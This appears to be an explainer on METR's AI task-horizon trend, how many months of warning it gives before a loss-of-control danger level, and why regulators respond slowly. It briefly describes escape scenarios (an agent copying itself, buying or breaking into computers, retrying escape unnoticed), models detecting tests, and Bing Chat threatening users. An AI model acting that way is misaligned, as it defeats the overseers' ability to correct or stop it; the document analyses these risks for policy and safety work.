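# How much warning AI task-horizon trends give, and how long institutions take to respond

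## What do task horizon, warning time and response time mean?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a job without a person directing each step. Its task horizon is the length of job it can manage, measured by the time a skilled person would need for the same work. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and keeps a public chart of it. The longest horizon has grown from about two seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026, and lately it has doubled every few months.

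Because the trend is so regular, people can use it as a warning. If agents become dangerous at some horizon, anyone can extend the line to estimate when it will get there and how many months are left to prepare. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, foxphilip argues that an official with time to follow only one indicator should probably follow this one. But the number of months is of little use unless someone compares it with how long a parliament, a regulator or a company takes to act.

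### How METR measures a task horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It uses 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules worked out from examples, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

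METR first had professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, more than 800 times in all. It used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. David Rein, a co-author, told Filan in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP that completion times vary a lot between people, and that this kind of average keeps one very slow worker from dominating the figure. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no human times. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every try as a pass or a fail against a human standard.

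Agents mostly pass the short tasks and mostly fail the long ones. Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each agent's record:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the horizon. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

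Take an invented agent with h at two hours and β at 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve gives these chances:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. That gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, a difference of two doublings or a little more. "Task horizon" without a percentage means the 50% figure. The 80% figure is less reliable. One of the paper's main authors explained in a later note for METR that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the top and the bottom of the record separately. He wrote that METR had kept the simple curve partly because the 80% figure was something of an afterthought.

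Success rates also fall as tasks get longer in real records. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents in October completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through the midpoints of those two bands would cross 50% at a little over two hours.

A task horizon is measured by how long people take to do a task, not by how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do, so an agent that runs for twelve hours does not necessarily have a twelve-hour horizon. Repeating a task does not make it longer either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a crowd of people could split them up. An agent's success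 rate can also vary widely from task to task near its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A task horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure it. METR's reference person is like a new hire or a freelancer, skilled but unfamiliar with the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Even a fivefold difference is more than two doublings of the task horizon. A claim that agents become dangerous at a certain number of hours therefore means very little unless its author specifies which kind of worker those hours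 refer to.

Horizon estimates also depend on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, though the model was the same. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer had measured human times. To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks it passes, and it was running out of tasks that the best agents failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for one of these agents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as 5 to 66 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

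### Why long tasks bear on loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. Kwa and colleagues cite one such danger, an AI that copies itself and adapts outside human control, as a reason for measuring AI abilities. Such an agent would have to find computers to run on, pay for them or break into them, and notice and repair failures. It would have to do this without help, and each step would depend on the last. METR's longer tasks test the same ability to work through dependent steps alone, but in a harmless setting. A typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes a new fault.

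When an agent gets stuck every twenty minutes, a person has to step in each time and sees what it is doing. This unplanned supervision disappears as task horizons lengthen and agents get stuck less often.

Rein told Filan that METR concentrates on software partly because the threats it worries about most depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. He also thinks task length captures something other tests miss. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, but they failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. His intuition, which he calls mushy, is that a task's length reflects the number of actions it requires more than the expertise.

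The other link is AI research. Much of the work of building AI systems is software engineering, so agents with long software horizons can do more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI calls this process, in which AI speeds up the development of future AI, recursive self-improvement, and says that keeping human oversight through it will require solving new technical and governance problems. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how each model arrives sooner than the one before, which leaves less time to check that it is safe before it starts helping to build the next. Kwa and colleagues expect that automated AI research would, if anything, also speed up the horizon trend. That would shorten the warning time while people were relying on it.

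Neither link is strong. A horizon measures what an agent can do, not what it will try to do. Skill at tasks that a computer can grade may also transfer poorly to work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. An agent with a very long horizon on METR's chart could still be a poor independent researcher.

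### The danger level, and two examples of it

The danger level is the task horizon at which an AI system would pose a serious risk of loss of control. There is no agreed value, so the two values below are examples to make the arithmetic concrete.

One is a work-month, about 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it as the target of their forecast. They cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote in 2023 that a system able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would be able to write large applications, found companies and make new scientific discoveries. They add that new employees take about a month to settle in and start being useful, so an agent with that horizon might learn the background to a job as an employee does. They say only that they "cannot rule out" that such a system could cause catastrophic harm.

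The other is a work-year, about 2,000 hours (fifty weeks of forty hours). foxphilip gives a reason to think this length is a threshold. If people can split even very complex problems into year-long pieces, then an agent with a one-year horizon might be able to solve anything in its field that people can solve. A work-year is twelve times as long as a work-month, or about 3.6 doublings.

Either figure may mean little once agents reach it. METR's note calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks at the time were all self-contained, while most jobs that take a person months involve working with other people. According to the note, those tasks could not show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. The danger surely also depends on how much access an agent has and how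 closely people monitor it.

### Warning time, triggers and response time

Warning time is the number of months between a signal that people can act on and the danger level. With a steady trend it follows from three quantities:

warning time = (doublings still to go × doubling time) − measurement lag

The doubling time is the number of months the best horizon takes to double. The measurement lag is the time between a model gaining a capability and someone publishing an estimate of it. Suppose METR reports a horizon of 21 hours and the danger level is a work-month, which is three doublings away. If each doubling takes four months and the measurement lag is one month, the warning time is eleven months.

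A trigger is a measured level, fixed in advance, at which a stated action becomes due. Anthropic has set itself a trigger at the point where help from its own AI doubles the pace of its research, so that twelve months bring the progress that used to take twenty-four. Rodriguez reports that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. A trigger could also be set as a task horizon in hours. The margin is the distance between the trigger and the danger level, counted in doublings, so a trigger at 21 hours with a danger level of a work-month has a margin of three. A false alarm occurs when the trigger is reached but the danger does not follow, or follows much later than assumed. A missed alarm occurs when the danger level is reached before the trigger is, or before the response is in place.

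Every response has three stages: noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying it out. For example, rain starts getting into a family's house through a slipped roof tile on 1 August. Nobody goes up to the attic, so the family doesn't notice until they see a stain on the bedroom ceiling on 1 September. They spend the month collecting quotes and arguing with the insurer, then hire a roofer on 1 October. The roofer is busy and finishes on 15 November, two weeks after the first big storm on 1 November.

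Response time runs from the signal to a protective measure that works, so it includes both deciding what to do and doing it. The family's response time was two and a half months from the stain, but their warning time, from stain to storm, was only two months, so the ceiling came down. They had also taken a month to notice the problem, which shortened their warning by a month. If somebody had looked in the attic on 1 August, the same slow roofer would have fixed the roof by mid-October, before the storm.

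With AI, noticing means testing models. METR says that it typically needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and that it does not evaluate every notable one. Some capabilities also exist for a while before outsiders can see them. According to Rodriguez, METR's recent review of Anthropic covered three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Deciding might mean a vote in a legislature, or a company's choice to hold back a release. Carrying out means building what was decided on, such as a monitoring system or an inspectorate. A government that has just passed an AI law has finished deciding, but it may not yet employ anyone who knows how to inspect a model.

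## How many months of warning does the trend give?

The answer depends on how far today's best agents are from the danger level. Press reports of METR's latest update put GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at about a work-week, or 40 hours. Written in terms of horizons, the warning time is:

warning time = doubling time × log2(danger level ÷ present horizon) − measurement lag

The log2 term counts doublings. Doubling 40 hours twice gives 160, so a work-month of 167 hours is 2.1 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour work-week, so it is 5.6 doublings away.

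Two months is a reasonable allowance for the measurement lag. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February 2026, and by Lee's account the model had then been out for nearly two months. With that allowance, the formula gives the following:

| Danger level | Doublings to go | Warning if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Warning if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 12 months | 5 months |
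| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 38 months | 18 months |

METR originally estimated that task horizons double every seven months, and its latest estimate is every 3.6 months. At the latest pace, someone who read METR's update when it came out on 20 November 2026 would expect agents to reach a task horizon of one work-month in about May 2027 and one work-year in about May 2028.

The doubling time matters most, because halving it halves the warning before the lag is counted. An error in the present horizon matters less. If the true horizon is 20 or 80 hours rather than 40, the warning changes by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. But METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is much wider, from about 5 hours to 66, which is 3.6 doublings. At the latest pace, that is 13 months, nearly twice the time it takes to get from a work-week to a work-month.

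The lag may also be longer than two months, because METR's chart covers only public models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the three internal models that METR reviewed at Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November. A four-month lag would cut the warning before a work-month horizon from five months to three. Outsiders may also get a reading on one model just as its successor arrives. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). METR published its update on the older GPT-6 Astra three days later.

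### How the estimate of the doubling time has changed

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with hints of a faster pace in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, those hints rested on six data points and suggested a doubling every three to five months. That August the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, against 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He called this somewhat faster than before, "but not much faster".

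In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, the revision with the larger task suite. It gave the doubling time for three periods under the old and new tasks:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of period more than halves the estimate. The choice of tasks shortens it by a further fifth or so in the two recent periods, although the sets of models mostly overlap. On the new tasks METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. (The 2019 row hardly changes because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their old scores.)

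METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for its new estimate of the doubling time since 2023. At that rate, the 5.6 doublings to a work-year would take 20 to 30 months, before accounting for the lag.

On METR's update of 20 November 2026, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between January's doubling times of 89 and 131 days. METR warns in the update's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so the 3.6-month figure may be less precise than it looks.

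Still, the slowdown that some people expected has not appeared. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would lengthen again towards seven months in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes, and argued that companies could not keep multiplying their spending on it for much more than a year. Forecasters have more often predicted too little progress than too much. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already felt much too conservative, because METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A horizon of one work-week, or about 40 hours, in November is at the upper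 end of her January range.

Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 are open to doubt because some of their measured speed probably came from a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024, so the best models passed through the easy range early in the period people now extrapolate from. Outside that range, Fithian found that difficulty rises almost evenly with each doubling, which supports using the formula,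 at least as far as the tasks are concerned.

The faster pace may also be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models heavily in both fields because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

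### What if each doubling is shorter than the last?

The calculations so far use a constant doubling time. If AI helps to build better AI, each doubling could take less time than the one before.

Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor. The doublings then last 3.6 months, 3.24, 2.92 and so on, and n of them together take:

3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

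As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total time for all future doublings can never pass 3.6 ÷ 0.1, or 36 months, which is ten times the length of the first. No real process would fit infinitely many doublings into three years, since chips, data or the time that experiments take would slow it at some point. But as long as the trend holds, the warning time can't exceed 36 months, however high the danger level is.

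| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a work-month | Months to a work-year | Ceiling in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4 | 20.3 | none |
| 10% | 7.0 | 16.1 | 36 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 12.9 | 18 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 10.4 | 12 |

These figures leave out the measurement lag. Shrinking doubling times hardly matter if the danger level is a work-month, because only two doublings remain, but they matter a lot to anyone who feels safe because they think the danger level is far off. If agents only become dangerous at a work-century rather than a work-year, steady doublings give another 24 months of warning. That falls to ten months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and to four if each takes 20% less.

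The record up to 2025 favours steady doublings. Using models released up to March 2025, METR compared an exponential curve, in which every doubling takes the same time, with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted much better. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, included a curve in which each doubling took less time than the last. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that this curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of that year, had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

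Then, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a four-hour time horizon at 80% success in early 2026. The curve was off by a factor of nine in December but only a few months late by spring. A single model near the limit of what METR's old tasks can measure can't show which curve is right.

If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the chart would be slow to show it. After two doublings, or about seven months, the doubling time would have fallen by 19%, which is about as much as METR's estimate moved in January just because METR changed its tasks. Looking inside a company that does AI research would be a better way to find out whether AI is speeding up that research.

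### What METR found at Anthropic

METR did so between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and records of how much researchers used AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length. On 5 November, METR published a public version of its roughly 100-page report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

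METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

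METR also estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports this figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. The AI mostly assists people and makes few contributions entirely on its own. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed differs from the company's.

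If this acceleration applied fully to task horizons and the 3.6-month doubling time did not already include it, the doubling time would fall to 1.8 months. Task horizons would then reach a work-month in less than four months and a work-year in ten, before subtracting any lag. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the work-year would be between 16 and 7 months away.

That condition is far from certain. A doubling time fitted over several years can hide a recent change. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Naam's less alarming explanation is that Anthropic had been behind and improved faster than the frontier because it was catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth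 in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not fully rule out this explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. METR adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

A one-off speed-up also differs from shrinking doublings. If research went twice as fast and stayed there, each doubling would take half as long as before, but the next would be no shorter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives an argument for why it might not stay there. She writes in a personal capacity and did not see the unredacted report. Her reasoning goes like this:

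1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and more training compute is the other. To double the overall pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour gets a boost, the boost has to be the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
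3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. After several months at the faster pace, the boost needed today is perhaps ten times.

A tenfold boost is close to the twelvefold boost employees reported, although METR gave those reports little weight. In the same model, ideas get harder to find, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to keep progress at twice the pace. Doubling times shrink only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. Cotra thinks this could well happen, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. After METR's findings came out, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project told reporters he was very worried about humanity losing control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months,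 but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it is not confident in the conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Cotra, that includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, the finding that matters most for whether doubling times will shrink. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

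McCandlish's agreement adds some credibility, as does the fact that METR does not accept payment for its work. Without METR's visit, the public would have had a more reassuring picture. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration.

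### Are horizons shorter in real work?

Everything above relies on tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Real research is messier, and the evidence suggests more warning time there.

On the judgment-heavy tasks in METR's November update, models failed to design a useful evaluation and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for these tasks, so the formula can't be applied to them.

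OpenAI has published better data, drawn from the tasks its researchers give to agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

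The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the horizon on OpenAI's own work must have more than doubled in those seven months, at least at low success rates. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. That rate is a rough estimate from four numbers, but it is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and faster than the old one of seven.

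Naam makes the strongest case that the benchmark trend is misleading. Using the OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 80% horizons that people infer from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

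Naam's and METR's growth rates could both be right, but for different success rates. OpenAI's agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, so the curve of success rate against task length is higher and flatter in October than in March. When the curve changes this way, the horizon grows quickly at low success rates and slowly at high ones. Extended to 80% success, the curves give horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. That is hardly any growth and is close to Naam's figure, though it relies on extending the curves well outside the data.

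Which success rate matters for loss of control is debatable. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* commented that high reliability is necessary when failure has serious consequences or success is hard to check. An agent trying to escape its operators would need high reliability if they would catch a failed first attempt, but not if it could try again unnoticed.

Another reply to Naam is that part of the gap comes from whose hours are counted, since METR times newcomers to a project and OpenAI's estimates may be for experienced staff. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of ten, or about 3.3 of the five doublings in the 33-fold gap. The 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found on its own code would turn OpenAI's 2.2 hours into 11 to 40 contractor hours, and the top of that range is the work-week METR reportedly found.

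The tasks may also have changed. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's caution that its researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved. If the new tasks were harder but the same length, the success rates understate the improvement. The article also reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so OpenAI's rate implies a doubling every 3.7 months and Epoch AI's every 4.3 months, a much smaller speed-up than the twofold one at Anthropic.

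The real-work figures are weaker evidence against shrinking doubling times than Naam suggests, because AI can speed up research without doing long projects alone. Agents still fail at most of those projects, but METR found that the acceleration at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people. An agent that reliably does 16-minute jobs can save the researcher who checks them a great deal of time. According to the iXBT article, most OpenAI researchers still credit people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them believed he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

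If Naam is right about the whole gap, the warning is 18 months longer, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. If a factor of ten within that gap is just the difference between contractors' and insiders' hours, about six of those months remain. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even the full factor of 33 adds only eight months to the wait for a work-year task horizon.

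## Why is it hard to time the regulation of a fast-changing technology?

Warning time is useful only if people know how to respond. A government that acts early has to write rules for systems nobody has seen yet, but if it waits, companies and customers may already depend on the technology and resist change. Scholars were debating this problem decades before anyone measured AI task horizons.

### Collingridge's dilemma

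David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but at that stage they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

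The history of cars, which Collingridge studied, shows why regulation is hard to time. In 1900 a government could have imposed almost any rule on cars because few people owned one, but it had no way of foreseeing smog. By the time the smog came, planners had laid out whole cities around driving. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies, businesses and habits grow up around a technology, so changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that the people who profit from a technology organise to defend it.

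The obvious remedy is to predict the harms better. Collingridge did not put his hopes there. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people will always make mistakes, so he looked for decisions they could correct cheaply once they found the mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, his advice included:

- keeping several technical options open, so that nobody depends on just one
- preferring designs with a low "control cost", his term for the cost of putting a mistaken decision right
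- choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows the control cost in advance
- being wary of projects with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending or specialised infrastructure

A country with many small power stations of different kinds can abandon a bad design and lose far less than a country that has spent twenty years building three enormous ones.

Mistakes with AI are easy to correct in some of these ways and hard in others. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own computers. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Investors will want that money back. Collingridge also thought competition makes mistakes harder to correct, because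 rivals try to develop the same approach faster and stop looking for alternatives. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure among AI companies. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

Collingridge wanted society to move in small steps and learn from each. Genus and Stirling admire this approach but think it is hard to follow when a problem calls for large changes quickly.

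### The pacing problem

In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that regulators face a "pacing problem", because technology is changing exponentially and they cannot keep up. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) applies his argument to the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Then ChatGPT came out, and negotiators were still arguing over how to treat general-purpose models in the final weeks of talks in late 2023.

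In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Margan points out that regulators often wait on purpose, to avoid stifling a young industry or wasting effort on a product that soon disappears. He reserves the term "pacing problem" for an unreasonable lag. He warns that waiting for AI to mature may not work, because the technology can change so much during drafting that the rules are irrelevant when they come into force. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that some rules decide which models need extra checks by how much computing power went into training them, but developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers.

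Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem are different problems, though people often mention them together. A parliament that could pass and enforce a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know which early technologies to restrict, and if it waited to find out, it would face entrenched interests. An ordinary parliament that could foresee every harm would know which law it needed, but might still take years to pass it. Better forecasts would help the first parliament but do little for the second, which needs faster procedures or slower technology.

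Real governments have both problems, and each makes the other worse. Officials who wait for better evidence act later, and by then their evidence is about an older technology.

The pacing problem affects technical standards and safety research as well as law, according to participants in discussions summarised in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that an international standard on managing AI risks had taken four to five years, which he thought far too long. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that AI capabilities grow exponentially or faster while the ability to control them grows "linear at best", though this is his impression rather than a measurement. If he is right, the gap will widen every year even if safety research never slows down.

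### What exponential growth adds

If a response takes a fixed time, exponential growth multiplies the task horizon while people wait:

growth during the delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay | Horizon multiplies by, if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon multiplies by, if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 102 |

Halving the doubling time squares the multiplier, which is why the right-hand column grows so quickly.

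Suppose a government starts work on a rule when the best agents have a horizon of 40 hours, and the rule takes effect 12 months later. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will by then be about 131 hours. If the danger level is a work-month, or 167 hours, the rule takes effect about two months before agents reach that level. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 400 hours when the rule takes effect, and agents will have passed the danger level four and a half months earlier.

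People who plan from recent experience can underestimate how fast horizons will grow. At the latest pace, a horizon of 40 hours today implies a horizon of about four hours a year ago, a gain of 36 hours. Someone who expects the same gain over the next year will prepare for a horizon of 76 hours, about a fifth of what the trend would give.

An agent's danger does not grow in proportion to its horizon. It might rise by a similar amount with each doubling of the horizon, in which case a year's delay always adds 3.3 such increases, and the speed of the trend matters more than its exponential shape. The shape does matter a great deal for rules with fixed numerical thresholds. When the best public model has a horizon of 40 hours, a rule for agents with horizons above 100 hours would cover no public model, but at the latest pace it would cover the best one within five months.

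### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when AI improves faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. If they act too early, they may adopt measures that do not work or even do harm, and those measures can become hard to remove, as Collingridge worried technologies would. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprotected when the harm arrives.

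Evidence about AI is slow to arrive partly because developers keep important information private. Tests before release also do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models have become better at telling when they are being tested. The report itself illustrates the delay. It came out in February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, and put the length of coding task that agents could reliably complete at about half an hour. That matched the best 80% horizon at the end of 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The report also concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but for policymakers reading it in the spring, that conclusion applied to the previous generation of models.

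The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the risk of waiting more strongly, warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could "make mitigation impossible". It suggested that early-warning systems might ease the dilemma, either by tying particular measures to new evidence of risk or by requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. Under the second approach, the developer has to wait when evidence is missing, rather than the regulator.

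Many people in the policy debate would rather wait for evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published an account of what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it occurs, and a run of successes can mislead. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful missions helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before it exploded on its tenth.

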